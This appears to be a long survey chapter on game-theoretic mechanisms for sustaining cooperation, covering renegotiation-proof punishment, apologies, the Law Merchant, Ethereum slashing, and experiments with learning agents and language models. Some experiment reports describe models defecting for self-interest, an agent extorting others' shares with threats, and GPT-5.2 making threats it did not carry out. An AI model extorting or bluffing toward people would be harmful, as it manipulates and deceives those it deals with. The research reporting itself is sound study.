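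Van Damme (1989), in *Renegotiation-proof equilibria in repeated prisoners' dilemma*, shows that punishments can survive renegotiation if they leave the punisher better off. If players are patient enough, such punishments can sustain any feasible outcome that gives both of them more than mutual defection. This disproves Farrell's 1983 conjecture that only mutual defection would survive renegotiation in the prisoner's dilemma. In a reply, *Renegotiation-Proof Equilibrium* (1989), Farrell and Maskin accept the correction and add that cooperation survives renegotiation at exactly the discount factors at which it is a subgame-perfect equilibrium.

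For the backup owners, that means δ = 0.5, where a fixed number of repayment rounds is not enough. A lottery that both owners can observe solves the problem. The defector repays for one round, and the lottery then adds a second round with probability 2/3.

Farrell and Maskin also give a general condition for two patient players. For each possible offender, there must be a pair of moves that gives the victim at least its usual payoff and the offender less than its own, even if the offender switches to its best reply. In the backup example, the offender keeps the files and the victim deletes. The victim gets 5, and the offender's best reply to deletion would earn it 1, less than the usual 3. Günther (2017), in *A Note on "Renegotiation in Repeated Games"*, gives a counterexample to one step of their proof, but the backup example doesn't depend on the theorem, since the calculations above show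 directly that Payback works.

Some games have no such moves, or only weak ones. Two firms that compete by choosing quantities can share the maximum joint profit only if each gets more than a ninth of it. If they compete on price, each must get at least almost a third, because a firm can undercut any price at which its rival makes money, so the rival can't easily profit while punishing it. Farrell and Maskin show that renegotiation rules out all cooperation in a variant of stone, paper, scissors.

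Renegotiation can also affect how agents divide the gains. *Strategic Renegotiation in Repeated Games* (Safronov, 2025) models the bargaining explicitly and predicts essentially one outcome, in which each agent's payoff is proportional to what it could gain by deviating from cooperation.

### Contrite tit for tat

In 1986 the economist Robert Sugden described a strategy later called contrite tit for tat. Each of the two partners has a standing, and as in indirect reciprocity, an agent loses good standing by defecting against a partner who is in good standing. In the version that *Equal Pay for all Prisoners / The Logic of Contrition* (Boerlijst, Nowak and Sigmund, 1997) describes, one act of cooperation restores good standing. An agent using the strategy starts by cooperating, and defects only when it is in good standing and its partner is in bad standing.

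The table shows what happens when A defects by mistake in round 1. Each cell gives A's move and then B's, with their scores.

| Round | Ordinary tit for tat | Contrite tit for tat |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Defect, cooperate (5, 0) | Defect, cooperate (5, 0) |
| 2 | Cooperate, defect (0, 5) | Cooperate, defect (0, 5) |
| 3 | Defect, cooperate (5, 0) | Cooperate, cooperate (3, 3) |
| 4 | Cooperate, defect (0, 5) | Cooperate, cooperate (3, 3) |

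The strategies diverge in round 3. Under ordinary tit for tat, the agents keep taking turns defecting, and each averages 2.5 a round. Under contrite tit for tat, A lost its standing in round 1, so it accepts B's retaliation. B was entitled to retaliate and stays in good standing.

Contrite tit for tat and Payback are the same protocol. In both, agents with equal standing cooperate, an agent in good standing punishes a partner in bad standing, and an agent in bad standing repays. A state-by-state comparison shows that their rules prescribe the same move after every history, so the thresholds of 2/3 and 1/3 also apply to contrite tit for tat.

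Boerlijst and colleagues tested how well contrite tit for tat spreads by simulating populations that began with unconditional defectors. They introduced random new strategies that could take standing into account, and strategies with higher scores grew at the expense of others. With a temptation payoff of 5.5 and the other payoffs as in the backup example, 79 of 100 runs ended with contrite tit for tat or close relatives of it. With a temptation of 3.5, 71 did. This was also the main outcome at a temptation of 5, the value in the backup example.

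#### When partners disagree about who erred

These simulations included mistaken moves but not mistaken observations. If A wrongly believes that B defected, the two agents disagree about who is in good standing, and contrition stops working. In the next table, both cooperate in round 1, but A mistakes B's move for a defection.

| Round | A | B | What A believes | What B believes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
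| 1 | Cooperates | Cooperates | B defected without cause | Both cooperated |
| 2 | Defects | Cooperates | A is punishing B, and B is repaying | A defected without cause |
| 3 | Cooperates | Defects | B defected without cause | B is punishing A, and A is repaying |
| 4 | Defects | Cooperates | A is punishing B, and B is repaying | A defected without cause |

Each agent follows the protocol perfectly and regards itself as the victim. They average 2.5 a round, as under ordinary tit for tat.

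A strategy called Pavlov recovers from such errors. It cooperates if both agents made the same move in the previous round, and defects otherwise. After a misperception, both agents defect for one round and then cooperate again. But under Boerlijst and colleagues' condition, Pavlov is not stable with the backup payoffs at any δ below 1, because one round of punishment is too short.

Prudent Pavlov is a variant of Pavlov that resumes cooperation only after two rounds of mutual defection. It too recovers from misperceptions. With the backup payoffs, it is stable when δ is above about 0.62, a slightly lower threshold than Payback's.

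Agents recovering from an error therefore face a trade-off between mutual defection and repayment. Mutual defection works even if they disagree about who defected first, since both do the same thing, but both would prefer to skip it and may renegotiate to do so. Repayment is harder to renegotiate but requires agreement about who owes whom. Agents can use repayment if they have a reliable shared record. If each relies on its own observations, they may do better with a short period of mutual defection.

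### How much an apology must cost

If an agent that has defected can transfer money, it can compensate its victim at the start of the next round instead of waiting for the victim to defect in return. Both can then cooperate immediately. Suppose the victim defects until it receives a payment x.

A payment deters defection if its present value, δx, is at least the 2 that the defector gained. The defector is willing to pay if x is no more than the benefit of restored cooperation, which is worth 2 in the current round and in every later one, or 2/(1 − δ) in total. An apology therefore works when

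2/δ ≤ x ≤ 2/(1 − δ).

At δ = 0.9, any payment between 2.22 and 20 meets both conditions. At δ = 0.6 the range is 3.33 to 5, and below δ = 0.5 no payment works. Compensation in money therefore works at the same discount factors as permanent retaliation. It requires less patience than one round of Payback because the designers can choose the amount, whereas the size of a repayment in kind depends on the payoffs of the game.

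An apology below the minimum doesn't distinguish an agent that defected by mistake from one that defects on purpose, because the deliberate defector could pay it every time and still gain. The minimum rises if victims can miss defections. If they notice only half of them, the payment has to be at least 4.44 at δ = 0.9.

The Anh Han, Luís Moniz Pereira, Tom Lenaerts and Luis Martinez-Vaquero have studied apology in evolving populations whose agents can first commit to cooperate. They too found that apologies resolve conflicts only if they are costly enough, and that agents who have made a commitment use costlier apologies because these help expose partners who committed in bad faith.

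A payment large enough to deter defection may not fully compensate the victim. The victim lost 3 from the defection, so at δ = 0.9 it needs 3.33 one round later to break even. A payment between 2.22 and 3.33 deters defection but leaves the victim with a loss. If the payment is above 3.33, the victim gains from being cheated and might try to provoke a defection or falsely report one.

*Renegotiation-Proof Relational Contracts* (Goldlücke and Kranz, 2013) analyses two-player games in which every round has an action stage and a payment stage. It characterises the payoffs that players can sustain even when they can renegotiate.

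### The Law Merchant

An agent that cheats a partner it will never meet again has no reason to pay compensation unless its later partners find out that it didn't. In *The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade*, Milgrom, North and Weingast (1990) show how a judge with no enforcement power can solve this problem. Their model is inspired by medieval merchants, and they call the judge the Law Merchant.

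In the model, each trader meets a new partner every round and knows nothing about that partner's past. Each round has six steps.

1. **Query.** Each trader may pay a fee to ask the judge whether the partner has any unpaid judgments. Both traders learn who asked and what the answer was.
2. **Trade.** The two play a prisoner's dilemma.
3. **Complain.** A trader may pay a second fee to complain about the partner, but only if it made a query in step 1.
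4. **Judge.** If the complainant was honest and the partner cheated, the judge awards damages.
5. **Pay.** The cheat may pay the damages or refuse.
6. **Record.** The judge adds any unpaid judgment to the record.

Traders who follow the protocol make a query unless they have an unpaid judgment against them. They trade honestly if both traders have made a query and neither has an unpaid judgment, and otherwise they cheat. A cheated trader complains, and a trader who loses a case pays if it has no other unpaid judgment.

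#### Why each step is worth its fee

Suppose that these traders have the backup payoffs and a discount factor of 0.9, a query costs 0.2 and a complaint costs 0.4.

- A trader who skips the query saves 0.2, but the partner will then cheat. Both score 1, where honest trade would have brought 3.
- A trader who cheats an honest partner gains 2, so the damages must be at least 2.
- A victim who complains pays 0.4 and receives the damages, so complaining is worthwhile if they are at least 0.4.
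- A cheat who refuses to pay will score 1 in every later round. One who pays will score 2.8, which is 3 less the fee for a query. The difference of 1.8 a round has a present value of 1.8 × 0.9/0.1 = 16.2, so a cheat will pay damages up to that amount.

Any award between 2 and 16.2 therefore makes the whole system an equilibrium. An award that works exists if the discount factor δ is at least about 0.53. The threshold is 0.5 for two partners who deal only with each other and use permanent retaliation, so strangers who never meet twice can cooperate at almost the same discount factor.

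A larger award would not deter cheating any better. If the damages exceeded 16.2, the cheat would refuse to pay. Victims would expect this and would not spend 0.4 on a complaint, so the judge would never hear about the cheating and the record would stay empty.

The same reasoning explains why payment has to restore a trader's good standing. If the judge kept reporting a judgment after the cheat had paid it, cheats would gain nothing by paying and would stop. Victims would then have no compensation to expect, and would stop complaining. In Ali and Miller's model of ostracism, Bob also had no compensation to expect, and kept quiet about Ann.

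Tying complaints to queries solves another free-rider problem. A trader who checks a partner's record helps deter cheating, but most of the benefit goes to others. The rule gives each trader a private reason to check, and the fees pay the judge even when nobody cheats.

The system can also work when its costs are high. In one of Milgrom and colleagues' examples, cheating brings in seven times the profit of an honest trade. A query costs a third of the honest profit, and a complaint costs three times the honest profit. Half the value of any damages is lost in the transfer, so a cheat has to give up 6 for the victim to receive 3. The system still works at δ = 0.9. If everyone follows the protocol, nobody complains or pays damages, so traders pay only for queries.

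#### What the judge has to know, and whether to trust the judge

In the Law Merchant system, the judge reports only whether a trader has an unpaid judgment. Almendares (2025), in *'The Law Merchant,' by Milgrom, North, & Weingast*, compares this with a blockchain that makes every past transaction public, and concludes that so much information is often unnecessary. Almendares also notes that the system depends on a central judge, which some blockchain projects want to avoid.

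The basic model assumes that the judge investigates every complaint perfectly, so false accusations are not a problem. Milgrom and colleagues also consider a judge who threatens to report a nonexistent judgment unless an honest trader pays a bribe. They find an equilibrium in which traders refuse, because they expect a judge who has been paid once to keep demanding bribes. The judge loses a fee when a trader refuses, and so does better not to ask. With the numbers above, this equilibrium requires δ to be at least about 0.68 instead of 0.53. Milgrom and colleagues consider it harder to stop a judge from taking bribes to conceal a real unpaid judgment, and leave that problem open.

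The model is more convincing as theory than as history. Milgrom and colleagues had in mind the Champagne fairs, the centre of European trade in the thirteenth century. Edwards and Ogilvie (2011), in *What lessons for economic development can we draw from the Champagne fairs?*, find that public courts enforced contracts there. The counts of Champagne ran four levels of courts, and by the 1260s the fair wardens could confiscate goods, impose fines and imprison people. The fairs, the model's best-known example, therefore do not show that voluntary payment can support large-scale trade, though the model's equilibrium doesn't depend on them.

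### Deposits: paying in advance

A fine deters an agent only if it will want to trade again. A deposit removes this condition, because each agent hands over a sum before it starts and loses some or all of the money if somebody proves that the agent defected.

For the backup owners, a deposit of 2 is enough if every defection leads to immediate confiscation. The deposit works at any discount factor, and even in a known last round, because the agent has already given up the money. A larger deposit can make up for poor detection. If only one defection in ten is detected, a deposit of 20 makes the expected loss equal to the gain.

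Deposits tie up money even when everyone behaves well. If a deposit of 20 units could earn 1 per cent a round elsewhere, it costs its owner 0.2 units a round, a tenth of what cooperation adds to the owner's score. Agents also need a custodian who won't steal the money, and a standard of proof strict enough to protect honest agents from confiscation. Deposits therefore work best for offences that leave cryptographic proof.

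The blockchain Ethereum uses deposits in this way. Its validators, the machines that propose and vote on blocks, must each deposit at least 32 ether, Ethereum's currency. If somebody submits two conflicting blocks or votes signed by the same validator, the network destroys part of the deposit and expels the validator, a penalty called slashing.

The penalty has two main parts. Since an upgrade called Pectra in May 2025, the validator immediately loses 1/4096 of its stake, or about 0.008 ether out of 32. About 18 days later, it loses a further amount that depends on how many others committed the same kind of offence at around the same time. If s is the share of all staked ether that belongs to validators slashed within about 18 days before or after it, the validator loses a fraction

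min(1, 3s)

of its stake.

| Share of all stake slashed in the same period | Further loss for each offender | Loss from a 32-ether stake |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.096 |
| 1% | 3% | 0.96 |
| 10% | 30% | 9.6 |
| One third or more | 100% | 32 |

A lone validator that signs two conflicting votes has probably made a mistake, such as running the same key on two machines, and can do little harm. Splitting the network into two conflicting decisions takes about a third of the stake. The factor of 3 therefore keeps the penalty small for isolated errors and takes the whole deposit from anyone who joins an attack large enough to succeed. But the formula doesn't account for intent, so the penalty also rises when a bug in popular software makes thousands of honest validators sign conflicting votes. This gives operators a reason to avoid the software that most others use.

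Unlike the Law Merchant's damages, slashing neither compensates victims nor restores the offender's place. The validator that includes the evidence in a block gets a small reward. The offending validator's owner can withdraw the remaining stake after about 36 days, but has to deposit again under a new key to return.

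## What learning agents and language models do with these mechanisms

Equilibrium proofs assume that agents know the protocol and can work out that following it is in their interest. Artificial agents often don't meet these assumptions. A reinforcement learner, a program that adjusts its behaviour to earn more reward, begins by acting almost at random and has to discover that defection brings punishment. A language model reads a description of the game and replies with a move, which may reflect habits from its training as much as calculation.

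Among learning agents and language models, a mechanism can fail because the other agents don't detect a defection, because they detect it but don't punish it, or because the defector doesn't respond to the punishment. Experiments usually report how much the agents cooperated, and a low figure could come from any of these failures.

### Learning to punish

Dasgupta and Musolesi (2023), in *Investigating the Impact of Direct Punishment on the Emergence of Cooperation*, ruled out the first failure by design. Their populations of five reinforcement learners played a prisoner's dilemma in pairs, for 2,000 episodes of ten rounds each. After every round, depending on the version, players could punish their own partner (direct punishment), two uninvolved agents could punish the players (third-party punishment), or both. The punisher always saw what the two players had just done.

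Each agent also had a public reputation score. It rose by 1 for cooperating and by 2 for punishing a defector, and fell by 1 for defecting and by 3 for punishing a cooperator. In half of the versions, agents could use these scores to choose their partners.

A punishment took 10 points from the punisher and 3 from the target, but anyone who punished a defector got a refund. With a refund of 7, the punisher lost 3 points overall, and no population learned to punish or to cooperate. With a refund of 12, the punisher gained 2 points, and all the populations came to cooperate.

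These agents never learned to accept the loss of 3 for the sake of a better reputation, which in theory could bring them better partners. Even with the larger refund, they learned to pick cooperators nearly every time but showed no general preference for partners who punished.

With the larger refund, populations that used both direct and third-party punishment cooperated the most and learned to do so fastest, but they earned the least, because each encounter gave agents two chances to punish a cooperator. Direct punishment alone led to slightly less cooperation and the highest total earnings. These populations often punished cooperators in the first 140 episodes or so, then learned that punishing defectors was profitable, and cooperation began to rise quickly around episode 350. Under third-party punishment alone, cooperation rose so early that agents may have met too few defectors to learn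 whom to punish, and some agents kept punishing cooperators.

The simulation knew who had really defected, so it could pay the refund without the proof of misbehaviour that separately owned agents would need.

### Punishing in proportion, and stopping when it does no good

In *Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games* (Tang, Kong and colleagues, 2026), a formula decides when to punish, instead of the learning agent. Each agent trains a neural network to predict which of another agent's possible actions would hurt it most. The agent treats the action the other took as a defection if the network gives that action a higher probability than a random guess would. The worst action gets the full fine, and milder ones get less. In a public goods game, an agent that contributed nothing received the full fine, while two partial contributions drew 79 and 70 per cent of it.

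The agent then checks whether its fines are working. It divides time into windows and counts a window as a failure if the opponent's defections have not declined. The probability of another fine is the share of past windows that succeeded. The first window counts as a success by default, so an opponent that always defects faces a fine with probability ½ after one failed window and 1/10 after nine.

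In the public goods game, five agents have one unit each, and their contributions are tripled and divided equally among them. A contributor gets back 0.6 of its own unit, so an agent gains 0.4 by withholding it. If all four of the others fine it, each fine has to exceed 0.1 to make withholding unprofitable. The learners needed somewhat larger fines. A fine of 0.3 produced full cooperation even when the punisher lost up to 1.4 per fine, but a fine of 0.2 did so only when the punisher lost 0.4 or less.

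Tang and colleagues also tested the method in four games played on a grid and compared it with two weakened versions. The figures are the group's total reward.

| Game | Full method | Untrained detector | Fines never ease off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin game (taking a partner's coins hurts the partner) | 24.6 | 0.01 | 24.6 |
| Snowdrift (clearing snow helps everyone) | 119.6 | 31.8 | 119.5 |
| Stag hunt (the best prey needs two hunters) | 19.0 | 0.01 | 19.0 |
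| Foraging (some agents can spoil the berries for others) | 439.3 | 60.6 | 438.8 |

Nearly all of the benefit comes from detecting defections correctly. Easing off punishment adds almost nothing when every agent is learning, because they soon stop defecting and there is nobody left to fine. It saves the punisher a lot against an opponent that always defects, but it also lets a stubborn defector escape punishment by holding out until the others give up. Tang and colleagues did not test an opponent that did this deliberately.

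The method also assumes away second-order free-riding, because agents fine defectors automatically and cannot leave punishment to others. Most of the rival methods made punishment an action that agents could learn, and these methods mostly failed to produce cooperation. One rival rewarded agents for punishing in line with the group's norms, and in the coin game its agents ended up punishing everything. The two studies show that learners cooperate once others punish defection reliably, but neither shows learners choosing to punish when doing so leaves them worse off.

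### Language models that prefer to reward

Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, gave language models that choice. Seven copies of a model played a public goods game for 15 rounds. Each round, every agent joined one of two groups and then decided how many of its 20 tokens to put into that group's pot. The pot was multiplied by 1.6 and shared equally. In one group, members could then spend a token to take three from another member or to give one. The other group had no sanctions.

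The agents saw everyone's contributions, sanctions and earnings, and remembered the last five rounds. But the experimenters shuffled the names every round, so an agent could punish someone for what they had just done but could not track anyone's behavior from one round to the next. The human figures come from an earlier experiment with the same design.

| | Average contribution | Joined the sanctioning group | Punishments for each reward | Earnings per round |
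|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 18.3 | 92.9% (final rounds) | 1.66 | – |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 99.6% | 0.06 | 46.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 98.5% | 0.05 | 45.7 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 97.5% | 0.00 | 48.1 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28.0% | 0.60 | 39.8 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 42.9% | 0.22 | 43.7 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 100% | 0.71 | 41.5 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 70.5% | 0.88 | 37.0 |

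The o1 and o3 reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, contributed less than the ordinary models. Copies of o1-mini contributed five tokens or fewer 69 per cent of the time, and explained that giving nothing maximised their own payoff.

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues conclude that reasoning tends to undermine cooperation, but their results for o3-mini are mixed. With more reasoning effort, it contributed more and used a larger share of punishments, but its earnings fell. At high effort it averaged 37 tokens a round, less than the 40 each agent would have had if nobody had contributed or punished anyone. The 37-token average comes from a single run, so it may be a fluke.

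The ordinary models cooperated but almost never punished. GPT-4o used virtually no punishments, so deterrence can't explain why it contributed. It seems to have been inclined to contribute, and a group of such agents may have no defence against a member that doesn't.

In *The Subtle Art of Defection*, Kulshreshtha, Du and colleagues (2025) tested groups with one such member. Four agents shared a resource, such as a fishery, for up to 12 rounds. In each round they discussed how much to take and then chose their own harvests. One agent followed a plan for uncooperative behaviour, and another part of the system revised the plan as the conversation went on. The table shows how many rounds the resource lasted on average.

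| Model | All four cooperative | One uncooperative |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 12 | 6.0 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 12 | 5.2 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 10 | 3.5 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 8 | 2.0 |
| Mistral Large | 6.7 | 4.6 |
| Mistral-7B | 1 | 1.0 |

Even with the best models, a single defector roughly halved how long the resource lasted. The weakest model depleted it even without a defector. The other agents could argue with the defector or change their own harvests, but the game's rules didn't let them fine or exclude anyone.

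The uncooperative agent followed one of six plans. Greed and grabbing resources early led to the fastest collapse, and threats ranked near the middle. The agent used these threats to extort other agents' shares, so the result is weak evidence about threats meant to deter defection. The plan to punish others did the least damage, because the agent acted only after another agent had taken too much.

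### Models that punish because the prompt says so

Language models can carry out a punishment protocol if someone gives them one. Warnakulasuriya, Dissanayake and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM-Agent Societies*, adapted Boyd and Richerson's model of punishment to a story about diners who split the bill. Ordering the expensive meal counts as a defection. Eight copies of Llama-3-70B, in two groups of four, each received one of four strategies in the prompt:

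- a punisher cooperates and punishes defectors;
- a moralist also punishes those who fail to punish, as a metanorm requires;
- an easy-going cooperator never punishes;
- a reluctant cooperator defects until somebody punishes it, and then cooperates.

The model always picked the meal its strategy called for and was highly reliable about whom to punish. Agents could then compare their score with that of a randomly chosen agent and switch strategies, with a probability set by a formula. A gap of 3 points gave about a 95 per cent chance of switching.

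The outcome depended on whether the prompt specified how many points punishers and their targets lost. When it left the penalties to the model, reluctant cooperators took over, in one case by the second of ten rounds. In the four runs where a punisher lost 1 point and its target lost 3 or 6, reluctant cooperators died out. Moralists took over completely in two of these runs and coexisted with punishers in the other two. There were only six simulations, and chance affected the balance between the two punishing strategies. The study shows that a model can apply a metanorm it has been told about, but not that it would adopt one by itself. The preference for rewards in *Corrupted by Reasoning* suggests that it often wouldn't.

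### Models that do not respond to punishment

Punishment can also fail even when someone carries it out. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, Teo (2026) ran a ten-round public goods game with groups of four copies of Qwen 2.5, an open model that comes in several sizes. Each member received 20 tokens a round and, in one version, could anonymously pay 1 token to deduct 3 from another member. These payoffs matched those in Engelmann and Nikiforakis's experiment with people.

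In the human experiments that Teo used for comparison, this option raised final-round contributions from 3.0 to 15.2 tokens. It did not raise contributions in any of the models.

| Model size (billions of parameters) | Final round, no punishment | Final round, with punishment | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 9.78 | 9.53 | −0.25 |
| 1.5 | 12.99 | 10.79 | −2.20 |
| 3 | 11.45 | 9.12 | −2.32 |
| 7 | 15.56 | 13.59 | −1.97 |
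| 14 | 12.47 | 10.29 | −2.18 |
| 32 | 8.01 | 7.50 | −0.51 |

Part of the explanation is that the models had less room to increase their contributions. Contributions from people who could not punish had fallen to 3 tokens by the last round, while the models still gave between 8 and 16. The 7-billion-parameter model could have given at most 4.4 more tokens, and only the largest model could have given nearly 12 more.

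Agents at three of the six model sizes also punished the wrong members, giving more punishment to those that contributed more. Some people do this too, often as revenge on cooperators who punished them. Revenge doesn't explain the models' behaviour, because the punishment an agent received in one round barely correlated with the punishment it gave in the next, and agents at two of these three sizes already targeted high contributors in round 1.

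The largest model is the most informative case because it mostly punished low contributors and its contributions still didn't rise. It may not have connected the fines to low contributions. The contribution prompts that Teo prints list past contributions and earnings but don't mention punishments, so an agent may have had to infer a fine from an unexplained drop in its earnings. If so, contributions didn't rise partly because the agents lacked information, and a protocol that told defectors why they had lost tokens might work better.

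Teo also renamed the sanction "deduction", "fee" or "points", which made no consistent difference. The program that read the models' replies counted unreadable answers as zero punishment, so the models probably punished more than was recorded.

### Threats between people and an AI

In *Playing Against the Machine*, Anwar and Georgalos (2026) studied an AI as a punisher of people who might defect. Their experiment had 234 participants, most of whom played seven repeated prisoner's dilemmas against GPT-5.2. In each round, both players earned 30 points if both cooperated and 17 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector earned 37 points and the other player earned none. Each game had an 80 per cent chance of continuing after every round, and both players saw every move.

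GPT-5.2 nearly always began by cooperating, and when the players couldn't chat, it punished almost every defection. Its punishments lasted 2.4 rounds on average, and about 60 per cent continued until the end of the game. One round would have been enough to deter defection, because defecting gains 7 points and a single round of mutual defection afterwards loses the defector an expected 0.8 × 13 = 10.4 points.

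Without chat, people still cooperated in only 49 per cent of rounds, and Anwar and Georgalos estimate that 40 per cent of them followed a strategy of constant defection. Against a partner that retaliates, such a player can expect 105 points a game, compared with 150 for constant cooperation. One conversation before the game raised cooperation to 84 per cent and almost eliminated constant defectors. A conversation before every round raised it only to 85 per cent. The partner was equally willing to punish with or without chat, so people seem to have responded much better to the threat of punishment once they had talked with the partner.

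Anwar and Georgalos classified what each speaker wrote in each conversation.

| Share of a speaker's contributions that contained | Chat before the game | Chat before every round |
|---|---|---|
| A threat to punish, both speakers | 53.2% | 32.9% |
| A threat to punish, people only | 10.9% | 1.6% |
| An offer to forgive or repair, both speakers | 12.1% | 10.6% |
| An offer to forgive or repair, people only | 4.7% | 2.5% |

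People who chatted with another person before every round never made a threat or an offer of repair in these terms. Their messages had a median length of two words.

When players chatted before every round, speakers carried out exactly half of the 108 threats that a later defection should have triggered. Speakers acted on 49 per cent of the 138 statements about forgiveness or repair that could be checked. They kept promises of conditional cooperation 98 per cent of the time.

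Anwar and Georgalos describe the participants as bluffing, but their counts suggest that GPT-5.2 did most of it. People made only about 14 threats in this version of the experiment, so at least 94 of the 108 must have come from GPT-5.2. The model often let a defection pass when it could talk, though it punished nearly every one when it couldn't. Renegotiation theory predicts this leniency, since both sides gain by agreeing to start again. The leniency did little visible harm here, perhaps because so few people were trying to exploit it.

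### Contracts, mediators and reputation

Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, made the broadest comparison of mechanisms so far, with six models and four social dilemmas. When the models played a single round with no mechanism, all of them defected throughout. Tewolde and colleagues then added one of four mechanisms:

- **Repetition.** The same players meet again and remember what happened.
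- **Reputation.** Players meet new partners each round and see their partners' past interactions.
- **Mediation.** Players can hand their decision to a mediator, whose plan is public and depends on who else has done so.
- **Contracts.** Players can agree on payments to each other that depend on what each of them does.

All four mechanisms can support the same cooperative outcomes in equilibrium, so the differences in the results come from how the models behaved. Contracts and mediation worked best among capable models. Repetition was much less effective when partners changed from round to round, which suggests that systems that rely on strangers reading each other's records may also work poorly.

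The prisoner's dilemma in the study shows why contracts are effective. Mutual cooperation gives each player 2 and mutual defection gives each 1, while a lone defector gets 3 and its partner 0. Suppose a contract makes a lone defector transfer 1.5 to its partner. Defecting against a cooperator then yields 1.5, less than the 2 from cooperating, and cooperating with a defector yields 1.5, more than the 1 from defecting. Cooperation is therefore better whatever the partner does. The transfer works like compensation that both sides agreed to in advance, so nobody has to decide whether to punish. But something has to observe the moves and enforce the transfer, and the experiment supplied both.

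The models mostly gave self-interest as the reason for their choices. When Tewolde and colleagues simulated a population in which the more successful models became more common, cooperation increased. Selfish calculation therefore seems less of a problem when the mechanism makes cooperation profitable. The comparison did not include costly punishment, so it can't show whether contracts do better than fines imposed by other agents.

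### Why the results conflict

The experiments disagree less than they seem to, because they broke down at different points.

| Experiment | Did agents see defections? | Did they punish? | Did the targets respond? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learners who lose 3 by punishing | Yes | No | Not tested |
| Reinforcement learners who gain 2 by punishing | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Adaptive fines | Yes, after training | Automatically | Yes |
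| GPT-4o and Llama choosing a group | Yes, but not who did it in earlier rounds | Rarely | Hardly tested |
| Qwen 2.5 with a punishment stage | Yes | Yes, often the wrong member | No |
| Llama-3-70B diners | Yes | As instructed | As instructed |
| People playing GPT-5.2 | Yes | Usually, without chat | Much better after a conversation |

None of these experiments includes the harder detection problems of distributed systems, such as a lost message that looks like a refusal, so their results are a best case for detection.

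Model generation accounts for some of the remaining differences. *Corrupted by Reasoning* used models from early 2025 or before, and its non-reasoning models contributed generously without much threat of punishment. The newer models in *CoopEval* never cooperated in single-round games, with or without reasoning. Models may be becoming less generous by default, which would make the mechanisms matter more. The Qwen models Teo tested are older and smaller still, so current models may not ignore fines as those did.

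Prompts matter at least as much. The models in *Corrupted by Reasoning* received no goal, the diners received a complete strategy, and the models in *CoopEval* received instructions to pursue their own interests. An agent's owner will usually give it some goal, so the models in *CoopEval* probably behave most like deployed agents.

Memory limits which punishments are possible. An agent that sees shuffled names can fine another agent for the current round but can't shun it later. GPT-5.2 could remember the whole current game, including the conversation, but started each new game with no record of the last.

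In theory, a known last round should matter a great deal because it removes the threat of later punishment. The largest version of Qwen 2.5 contributed 1.8 to 3.3 tokens more when the game had no fixed end, but its contributions hardly changed when the prompt announced the final round. Teo notes that larger models in another benchmark do defect in the last round. A protocol that works because a weaker model doesn't look ahead could fail when the model's owner upgrades it.

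For the 2023 reinforcement learners, a 5-point difference in the cost of punishing separated total failure from success. Cost explains less about how language models behave. GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5 could both spend 1 token to remove 3, yet one almost never punished and the other often punished contributors.

### Making amends

Penance seems to be almost untested. None of these experiments required an accused agent to accept a loss before the others would go on dealing with it. The 2023 reinforcement learners could regain a point of reputation each time they cooperated, but this is closer to ordinary good behaviour than to penance.

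The closest test is *From Apology to Action* (Ufeoshi, Di Stefano and colleagues, 2026), a study of apologies. It paired each of four models (Mistral Large 3, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) with a copy of itself and gave each pair the result of a prisoner's dilemma they had not actually played. Each agent decided whether to apologise, read the other's decision, and then chose to cooperate or defect in one more round.

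Scores were penalties, so lower was better. In the standard version, two cooperators got 2 each and two defectors 6 each, while a lone defector got 0 and its victim 10. Apologies were only words in one experiment, but in another, an agent that apologised could also take over some of the other's penalty. A lone defector would have to take on 2 to cancel its gain over mutual cooperation, and 8 to bring its victim's penalty back down to 2.

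Apologies were a poor predictor of what the agents did next. Claude apologised even after both sides had cooperated. Mistral apologised after being cheated, and then defected even when its partner cooperated. When GPT-5.5 or Gemini was the lone defector and then apologised and paid some compensation, both agents cooperated in the next round. This did not happen with Claude or Mistral.

These results don't show whether paying restores trust. The models chose whether to pay and how much, so those that paid may already have been inclined to cooperate. The payment changed only the scores they saw, and the game ended after the next move, so a selfish agent had no reason to cooperate, whatever it had just said or paid. Ufeoshi and colleagues also paired each model only with itself.

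A direct test of penance would need a game with no known end, in which agents refuse to deal with a defector until it has paid a stated amount. Experimenters could vary the amount to see whether small payments lead to repeated defection and whether large ones make agents abandon the relationship. They would also have to include false accusations, because an agent that refuses to pay for something it didn't do looks the same as a defector that refuses to pay.

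## Identity and shared records for deployed AI agents

Every mechanism so far depends on agents punishing the one that defected, and on that agent being unable to return easily under a new name. The penance protocols ensure this by controlling who may join. Open networks of AI agents often lack this control. An operator can start a new agent in seconds or change what runs under an old name without telling anyone.

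### What free names cost newcomers

*The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) analyzes what happens when agents can replace their names for free. In its model, members of a large population meet in random pairs to play a prisoner's dilemma. Each scores 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect, while a lone defector scores 2 and its victim −1. After each round, a share α of the players leave for good and newcomers replace them. Everyone can see the full history of every name, but no one can tell a newcomer from an existing player with a new name.

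If names are permanent, players can sustain cooperation by defecting against anyone who broke the rules in the previous round. This fails when new names are free, because a defector can change its name and be welcomed as a newcomer. Permanent retaliation by the whole population would deter this, but then a single mistake or troublemaker would end cooperation.

The convention that survives is for newcomers to "pay their dues". A newcomer cooperates with an established player, who defects against it with probability q. Consider an established player that defects and then changes its name. It gains 1 now. With probability 1 − α it is still playing in the next round, where it loses 2q on average if it meets an established player, and misses the chance to gain q if it meets a newcomer. The threat deters it when

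(1 − α)(2 − α)q ≥ 1.

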